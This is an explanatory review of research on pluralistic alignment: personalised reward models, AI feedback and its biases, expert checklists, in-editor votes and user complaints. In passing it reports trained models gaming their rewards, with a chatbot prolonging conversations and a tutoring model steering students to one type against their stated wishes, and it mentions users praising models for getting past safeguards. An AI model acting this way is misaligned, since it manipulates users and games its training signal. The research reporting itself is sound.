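Some disagreements never show up in the data. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, annotators can't express this difference by choosing among them.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the oral on the Community Alignment dataset, shows that this is a common problem. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Three answers were hand-picked, two for opposite values and one for a balance between them, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. The main analysis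 used two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

People in every country were spread widely around the middle of both scales. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. In English, the answers from all 21 models were almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41% of people were within the region the models covered, meaning they scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

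The spread in people's scores is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each person answered only about seven prompts per scale, so even people choosing at random would have got quite different scores, while each model's score was averaged over all the prompts. But this noise can't explain why every model was on the same side.

Developers usually get candidate answers by temperature sampling, drawing each one independently with some randomness in the choice of words. Only 15% of four-answer sets drawn this way included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing security values. Turning up the randomness didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer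 makes another of the same kind less likely. These shares rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for security values.

They also tested whether this matters for training. GPT-4o played an annotator who always favoured one value, and the team trained Llama models on its choices. When the candidate answers were drawn independently, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value only about half the time, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the answers were negatively correlated and came from a single model, the fine-tuned models won around 70% to 90% of the time. The test isolates the effect of the candidate answers, as intended, but it is weak evidence of how real people would rate the trained models, because the same GPT-4o judge chose the training answers and scored the results.

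The resulting dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, the earlier dataset of chatbot ratings, which makes the new dataset more useful for learning what one person likes.

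### Learning what each user wants

Personalisation is the most direct approach to pluralistic alignment. The reward model gets some information about the user and scores answers for that person. Jaques described three ways to do this.

The first is variational preference learning (VPL), introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024). An encoder network takes a few of a user's past comparisons and compresses them into a vector, a short list of numbers. The reward model then scores each answer given that vector, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies separately to each user. Training adjusts both networks to predict the user's other choices. In the example above, the vector only has to record whether someone likes short or long answers, and the model can then learn both gaps, +2.2 and −2.2. The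 groups don't need to be labeled in advance, but the developer does need to know which comparisons came from the same person.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored on several qualities. They simulated two kinds of users, one choosing the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and kept only the pairs on which the two conflicted. A standard reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 50% of choices correctly, no better than chance, and VPL predicted 75%. With four kinds of users, the figures were 53% and 61%.

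The second method replaces the vector with text. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents preference learning using summarization (PLUS), in which a language model writes a short summary of a user's past conversations for the reward model. The summariser earns a higher reward when its summary helps the reward model predict what the user chose, and training alternates between the two models. In a toy test with cat lovers and dog lovers, an untrained summariser wrote that one user liked short, factual information, while the trained one wrote that the user wanted to hear about cats and not dogs. Users can also read and correct a summary, which they can't do with a vector.

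PLUS did better than VPL in this study, which shares two authors, Wan and Jaques, with the VPL paper. On the test with helpful and honest users, PLUS scored 69% and VPL 58%, about the same as the standard model. VPL's advantage evidently depends a lot on the setup. Nam and colleagues suspect that compressing a user's history into a vector loses too much information.

In the best-known result for PLUS, GPT-4o with a summary of the user beat the default GPT-4o in 72% of comparisons. The summaries described 308 PRISM users who were not in the training data. A reward model judged the responses using the users' own survey answers about what they value in an assistant. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o can use a summary to match what people say they want, but the users never saw the responses.

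The results on people's actual choices are much weaker. For PRISM users whose earlier conversations were in the training data, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices in a new conversation, compared with 59.8% for the standard model. All the personalised reward models did poorly on users who were not in their training data. Nam and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026.

The third method is for users with no history. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) gives the chatbot a bonus during training for learning about the user. After each exchange, a separate model estimates the probability that the user belongs to each of several types. If the probability of the true type rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the chatbot gets a bonus of 0.3. Over a conversation, the bonuses add up to the total rise in that probability, so the chatbot gains nothing by prolonging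 it. When the researchers instead rewarded the probability itself at every turn, the chatbot learned to prolong conversations.

They tested the method on simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. According to a Gemini judge, the trained teacher personalised better than the baseline in 75% of comparisons but held the better conversation in only 40%. A version that rewarded gains in the logarithm of the probability personalised better in 74% and held the better conversation in 57.5%.

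Rewarding the teacher for certainty alone, whether or not its guess was right, led to a worse problem. The teacher steered students towards one type, and in one conversation it insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. To avoid this, the developer has to know each user's true type during training, which is easy with simulated students and much harder with real people.

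*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024), an oral at the workshop, takes an approach close to VPL's. The method encodes each of a user's past comparisons, averages the results, and uses the average to adjust the reward model. A second version uses the average to adjust the language model itself, through a modified form of DPO. On artificial data with two kinds of users, accuracy rose from 75% with no examples to 88% with three and 97% with ten. Kobalczyk and colleagues also ran the test with helpful and honest users. The pooled model again scored 50%, while the personalised reward model with ten examples nearly matched models trained separately for each group.

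Their most useful result is about which examples to collect. Suppose half of users always choose the more helpful answer and half the more honest one, and the two qualities have a correlation of ρ across answers. With a single comparison to go on, the best possible guess about a user's type is wrong with probability

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

If the qualities always conflict (ρ = −1), one comparison is enough to identify the user's type. If they are unrelated, a guess based on one comparison is wrong 25% of the time. The error rises to 37% at a correlation of 0.7 and to 50% at 1, where both types of users always make the same choice. Helpful answers are often honest too, so a choice between a typical pair reveals little about who is choosing. This fits the Community Alignment results, since in both cases the answers offered must be ones that people disagree about.

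The accuracy figures for helpful and honest users make VPL and the steerable method look better than they would in ordinary use, because both were tested on pairs selected for conflict, with only two clear-cut types of user. PRISM is closer to real use, and personalisation raised accuracy there by about three points. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a later test, reports that even the best current reward models still struggle to predict individual preferences.

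### Hadfield's case against preferences

Gillian Hadfield, an economist by training who taught law for decades, argued that individual preferences are the wrong target altogether. The abstract in ICML's *Alignment is social* gives the outline. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, the transcript of a later delivery of the talk at a FAR.AI event, fills in the steps:

1. People prosper by cooperating in groups. One person can specialise in fetching water and another in picking berries only if each is confident that the other will share.
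2. This confidence rests on shared judgments about which behaviour is acceptable, and on people's willingness to punish what isn't.
3. Groups reach those judgments through institutions, which for Hadfield include everything from talk around a campfire to courts. Institutions do more than add up what individuals want, and they shape what individuals think in the first place.
4. The judgments vary between groups, leave gaps and keep changing. No preference dataset or written constitution can capture them for long.
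5. AI systems that act among people therefore need the ability to work out what a community will accept, as a human newcomer does.

Hadfield gives the example of a robot trained to carry boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its training didn't cover vases. A human worker paid by the box walks around the vase. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker can imagine how the employer and neighbours would react to a broken one, and how the law would treat it.

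The claim about institutions is the easiest to dispute, since elections are institutions and they aggregate preferences. Hadfield allows for this by saying that institutions are "not just preference aggregation". But if aggregation is part of how societies settle on rules, then methods for aggregating preferences are incomplete rather than wrong.

Hadfield's ICML abstract makes three proposals. One is to build agents with "normative competence". *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines this as the ability to detect social sanctions, connect them to particular behaviour and adjust. Another is to use reinforcement learning to train models to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in debate. In many communities, for example, a good justification has to be consistent with what the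 speaker has argued before. The third is to have real juries of ordinary people decide whether a model's behaviour is acceptable.

The workshop poster *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also calls for normatively competent agents. Its example of an agent without this competence is an AI moderator that enforces a ban on slurs so rigidly that it expels minority users who have reclaimed the words. In *Normative Modules* (2024), an early experiment, agents with a component for reading sanctions learned to ignore an institution that had no real authority, at least when the surrounding group was large enough.

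In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), including Hadfield, report weaker results on a harder test. A newcomer joined a debate with two agents that followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others refused to share their reasoning. A newcomer with only a memory of past debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a frontier model. Components designed to infer norms helped a lot, but unevenly across rules and models. Newcomers also copied the group's meaningless habits along with the enforced rule, even when the researchers penalised them for it. Arbitrary rules enforced by withholding reasoning are an unusually hard case, and the newcomer was otherwise a small model. Still, Hadfield's programme depends on agents being able to tell a norm from a habit, which these agents could not do.

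### Objections from the FAR.AI audience

One listener asked whether each person already has a model of the shared norms that RLHF could extract. Hadfield agreed that people do, but said the norms keep changing. During the Covid pandemic, for example, what people expected of one another about wearing masks changed quickly, and a system trained on the previous month's judgments would have been wrong.

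That reply weakens Hadfield's objection considerably. A developer could ask annotators "would people here accept this?" instead of "which do you prefer?" and collect new answers regularly. The remaining difficulties would be how quickly norms change and how many communities there are. These are serious practical problems, but they don't show that asking individuals for their judgments is wrong in principle.

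Another listener worried that institutions could drift away from human interests. Every institution now depends on people to carry out its decisions, and if AI agents took over that work, people would lose a way to resist. Hadfield answered that AI can align with human institutions without taking part in them, and suggested citizen juries as a way to keep people in charge. Whether agents should ever vote or sit on juries is a separate choice for society. Hadfield also acknowledged that corporations, artificial entities with legal rights, have already influenced institutions greatly, and sometimes harmfully.

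However, alignment is hard to separate from participation. The 2026 essay proposes that AI agents help enforce rules and norms, and by Hadfield's own account, norms persist because they are enforced. Agents that punish violations at scale would therefore affect which norms survive, even if they never voted.

### What personalisation can answer

Researchers who favour personalisation can fairly argue that much of the disagreement in their data is about matters a community doesn't need to settle. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both of the datasets Pyatkin's team studied, and groups don't exclude people for preferring long answers. For such matters, the individual's preference seems to be the right target.

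These methods can also address the objection that preferences become outdated. A chatbot trained with the curiosity reward learns about its user during the conversation, and a PLUS summary can be updated as the user changes. In principle, they could learn from a community's choices instead of one person's, but none of these experiments tested this.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) makes a theoretical argument for personalisation by modelling companies that compete for users who want different things. Personalised models can lead to good outcomes for a diverse population even if no company's goals match any user's. Under the same condition, companies that must offer everyone the same model can reach an equilibrium where users gain nothing worthwhile. A stronger condition guarantees good outcomes even without personalisation.

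But that result, like VPL, PLUS and the steerable method, measures success by what each user gets from the model, without accounting for the effects on other people. If a user wants help writing a convincing lie about a colleague, a better model of that user's preferences makes the problem worse. Developers can add fixed safety rules, but someone has to decide what those rules are, and they can't do that from the preferences of the user making the request.

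## Feedback from AI models, experts and everyday users

Finding out where people disagree requires paying several annotators per question. Lambert attributes the large body of research on AI feedback to the cost of preference data. To collect AI feedback, a developer gives a language model what an annotator would get (instructions, a prompt and two answers) and asks which answer is better. The 2025 call for papers added AI feedback to the workshop's topics.

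One well-known set of instructions tells the AI judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that AI judges tend to prefer answers that are longer, that come first or that come from models similar to themselves. More labels from the same judge don't remove these errors, because they all go in the same direction.

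### Deciding which items need a person

In the second half of the workshop talk, Pyatkin presented a router that sends each comparison to either a human annotator or an AI judge. The aim is to pay for human judgment only where it helps.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons to label, and a human label costs $1 while an AI label costs 1 cent. The AI labels match the human labels on 95% of the 8,000 routine comparisons but only 65% of the 2,000 hard ones.

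| Who labels | Cost | Labels that match people's |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge only | $100 | 89% |
| People label a random 2,000 | $2,080 | 91% |
| People label the 2,000 hard ones | $2,080 | 96% |
| People only | $10,000 | 100% |

Most of the benefit depends on recognising the hard comparisons before anyone labels them. The last column also makes the human labels look more reliable than they are, because people probably often disagree on hard comparisons, and one person's label is then weak evidence of the right answer.

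*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts human effort into the rules and examples that guide AI annotators, rather than into particular hard cases. The AI annotators follow nearly the same written guideline as the human ones and see up to eight labelled comparisons before judging a new one.

### Correcting a biased judge

A developer can also have the AI judge label everything and use a small human-labeled sample to measure the judge's bias. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In another 500 similar pairs, people pick the longer answer 59% of the time, while the judge picks it 71% of the time. The judge's rate is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 58%.

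Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the penalty that DPO minimises:

corrected penalty = (average penalty using AI labels) − (average excess of the AI-label penalty over the human-label penalty, on the human sample)

If a different model wrote the answers in the human sample, weights adjust the second part to compensate.

They proved a limit on how much reward the trained model can lose compared with the best possible one. The part due to the human sample is proportional to √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is how often the judge and people disagree. For this part to be the same size, a judge that disagrees with people 40% of the time needs four times as many human labels as one that disagrees 10% of the time. The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model is right, and the guarantee weakens as β decreases. A second method drops the Bradley–Terry assumption, but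 it is slower because it has to generate new answers throughout training.

For the main tests of the DPO version, the researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels in existing datasets to imitate a bad judge, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. On a summarisation task, ordinary DPO trained on this mixture beat the reference summaries 65% of the time. The corrected version won 79% of the time, and DPO with all the true labels won 80%. For dialogue, the three win rates were 55%, 67% and 68%.

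These gains are large, but random flips don't imitate bias well. They make every preference look weaker without changing which answer wins more often, whereas a judge that favours long answers can change the winner. A more realistic test used a small language model as the judge and a much larger one in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs, and the correction raised the win rate from 72% to 79%, compared with 84% when the larger model supplied all the labels. This result is encouraging, though the test didn't use human judgments.

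The correction is also noisy when human labels are scarce, and extra AI labels can't fix that. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, argue that it is then better to remove only part of the bias. The best fraction to remove is approximately

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the bias that AI labels introduce into each training update, S is the noise in the human labels that the AI labels can't account for, and n is the number of human labels in each batch of training data. If B² is a hundredth of S, the best choice is to remove half the bias when a batch has 100 human labels and 90% of it when a batch has 900. The method estimates these quantities during training. Frankel and colleagues report that in tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters, it did better than earlier corrections when human labels were scarce.

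### Scoring written feedback

A written comment can contain much more information than a choice between two answers, but people who earn money or marks for their comments may write whatever scores well. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, an oral presentation by Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), uses proper scoring rules to address this problem.

A scoring rule awards points by comparing a report with the truth. It is proper if people expect their highest score when they report what they really believe:

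expected S(true belief, truth) ≥ expected S(any other report, truth)

Suppose a student thinks there is a 70% chance that a classmate's proof is correct. If the student's report is scored by 1 − (report − truth)², where truth is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.79 and reporting 1 gives 0.70, so the student does best by being honest. If the rule is 1 − |report − truth|, the expected scores are 0.58 and 0.70, so the student can score higher by exaggerating.

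*ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) extended this idea to text. A language model condenses the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then checks whether a student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The method treats an unmentioned point as a report of the average for that assignment. A proper scoring rule then scores the list, and the guarantee of honesty carries over as long as the language model doesn't reverse the student's meaning more than half the time. Asking a language model to grade the review directly has no such guarantee, and made-up comments can raise the expected score.

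There are many proper rules, but the earlier ones didn't match instructors' grades very well. Lu and colleagues look for the proper rule whose scores come closest to those grades. For each point, the rule has six numbers, one for each combination of what the student reported (yes, no or nothing) and what was true (yes or no). The best set is easy to compute because the problem is convex, which means the search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. In one assignment, the fitted rule gave a lot of weight to whether the algorithm's logic was correct and very little to whether the submission was well structured.

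They tested this on 516 student reviews from two algorithms classes. The fitted scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's grades, compared with 0.29 for the better of two earlier rules. The correlation may be lower on new reviews, because each assignment had only about 23 reviews and each point adds six numbers to fit. They also didn't test whether students write more honestly under the new rule.

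The method's main drawback is that it takes up the instructor's time, because it needs a trusted review for comparison. This requirement makes it hard to use for most preference comparisons, where the developer asks people because there is no known right answer.

### A dermatologist's checklist

Experts' time is especially expensive in medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Approved*, reduce the cost by having a dermatologist write down criteria that an AI judge can then apply. They wanted synthetic pictures of skin diseases for training diagnostic software, since real photographs are scarce and image generators often get the medical details wrong. The method works like this:

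1. The dermatologist writes a checklist for each of 20 conditions, covering location, type of lesion, shape and size, colour, and texture. For erythema multiforme, for example, the lesions should look like a bull's-eye.
2. The generator turns a real photograph of one condition into two synthetic images of another, keeping the same part of the body.
3. GPT-4o marks each of the five criteria as met or not met.
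4. The image that meets more criteria counts as the preferred one, and a version of DPO trains the generator on the result. If neither image meets more than two criteria, both count as bad.

Training used 1,024 pairs of images, of which 397 had a clear winner. Wang and colleagues then added synthetic images to 3,100 real photographs and trained classifiers to diagnose the 20 conditions. On 3,100 other real photographs, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 38.3% for a small classifier and from 49.9% to 55.0% for a stronger one.

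Only part of that improvement came from the checklists. Images made by the same method before the feedback training had already raised accuracy to 31.5% and 50.7%, so the feedback added about seven and four points. Most of that gain disappeared when one-sentence descriptions replaced the full checklists, with accuracy reaching only 32.8% and 51.2%.

Medical experts also checked 200 images from each method. The share that met at least three of the five criteria rose from 18.5% before the feedback training to 55.5% after it. "Doctor approved" is a generous description, since 44.5% of the final images still failed at least three criteria. The experts used the same checklists as GPT-4o, so they could also have missed flaws that the checklists leave out. The classifier results are better evidence because they come from real photographs.

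### Votes from inside a code editor

People also reveal preferences during their ordinary work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a free extension for the code editor VS Code that shows two models' suggestions for continuing a piece of code, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top one, Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote for the model that made the suggestion.

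The order is random, and neither suggestion appears until both are ready, so a faster model gets no advantage. But programmers accept fewer suggestions when they wait longer, so Chi and colleagues chose faster pairs of models more often. This cut the typical delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. That is about one vote for every 390 suggestions, so the cases that received votes may be unrepresentative. The typical vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, so it reflects what a programmer was willing to accept after a quick look, not whether the code worked a week later. Chi and colleagues suggest tracking how long programmers keep the code they accept.

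A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes produced a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding leaderboard and 0.48 with its general one. With three benchmarks of fixed coding problems, the correlation was between −0.15 and 0.10. Correlations across ten models or fewer are very imprecise, so the difference between 0.48 and 0.62 means little, but the ranking probably does agree more with the leaderboards than with the benchmarks. Smaller models tended to do better on the benchmarks than with programmers.

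The tasks probably explain much of this. Only 18% of the work resembled the algorithm puzzles common in benchmarks. When the researchers compared those puzzles with work on websites and servers, 28 of 90 head-to-head win rates changed substantially, but only six did when they compared Python with other programming languages.

These results bear on Pyatkin's closing question of when preferences still have advantages over rewards that can be checked automatically. A test suite can check code with little effort and will catch a bug that a programmer misses in seven seconds. But it gives no credit to code that is slightly wrong and still useful. Preference data can, which Chi and colleagues consider an advantage. A test suite also covers only the tasks that someone has written tests for. Preferences seem most worth collecting where the available tests leave out much of what users want.

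### Praise and complaints in chat logs

Chatbot users give feedback too, by thanking the chatbot, rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake. In the workshop poster *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such messages in two large collections of real conversations. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

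Feedback in users' messages is informative about them because people who complain often say what they wanted. It costs nothing to collect but is hard to find. With the team's improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

Praise can also mislead developers, because training on every praised answer would reward some of the worst ones. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in one of the collections many came from users trying to get around the model's safeguards. These users praised the model for complying and encouraged it to go further.

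Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite each criticised answer twice, once with the complaint and once from the original request alone. A reward model scored the version written with the complaint higher only 19% of the time when it wasn't shown the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. Training on complaints improved results on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

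Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute much of the apparent failure to the judges. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a strong model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. With real complaints, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%.

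In the real cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the strong model and 54% for the small one. In a related test with planted errors, a model's judgments were 72% accurate when it couldn't have fixed the error without help, and 88% accurate when it could. This suggests that a router could send a person the items that the AI judge can't solve.

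The results with planted errors are more convincing, because for real complaints "fixed" means that another AI judge thought the new answer had addressed the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. The two papers also conflict less than their titles suggest. Before running the test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Only 48% of the complaints passed this filter. The rest would be noise in training a model for everyone, but they are the kind of feedback needed to train a personalised one.

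### Robots that justify their advice

Matthew Luebbers's opening talk was about communication in both directions between people and robots, unlike these methods, in which information flows from people to the machine. According to ICML's *Explainable Decision Support and Justification for Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, the talk covered robots that recommend plans to human teammates, explain them, and justify them when the humans' and robots' expectations differ.

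*Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) is one of the studies behind this work. Participants played an online game in which they searched a maze for buried treasure while simulated drones scanned the maze with unreliable sensors and recommended where to dig. As the drones gathered more data, their recommendations sometimes changed abruptly, which could look like a mistake.

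The system justified a change only when the expected benefit outweighed the disruption of interrupting the player. It estimated the benefit from how much the new plan differed from the one the player presumably had in mind, both in expected treasure and in route, with nearby steps of the route counting more. In a small check, ten graduate students rated justifications timed this way 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 2.7 for justifications at regular intervals and 2.3 for justifications on every turn.

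This requires a model of the player, and Luebbers and colleagues used a simple one in which players still believe the last information they received and choose the best plan given that belief. The workshop's organisers criticised a similar assumption, that people choose rationally, although a mistake here may only lead to a badly timed message.

The main experiment had 91 participants in five groups. One group got no justifications. Two got a sentence comparing the results of the old and new plans, such as how many treasures each would probably find. The other two saw the drones' changing estimates of where treasure was, as percentages on the map. The table combines the groups that got the same kind of justification.

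| Justification | Moves that followed the advice | Treasures found | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected results | 83% | 8.9 | 1.35 s |
| Probabilities on the map | 73% | 7.4 | 2.06 s |
| None | 71% | 6.3 | 1.90 s |

Players who read about expected results followed the advice more and found more treasure than the other two groups. But on the turns when a justification appeared, they followed the advice 56% of the time, compared with 49% on the equivalent turns in the group without justifications, and this difference was not statistically significant.

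The drones' advice was generally good, so players benefited from following it. If it had been bad, the most persuasive justification would probably have done the most harm, and players who decide faster have less time to notice a problem. Persuasion also makes it harder to learn from feedback, because a person's approval of a plan is weaker evidence that the plan was good if a robot has just talked them into it.
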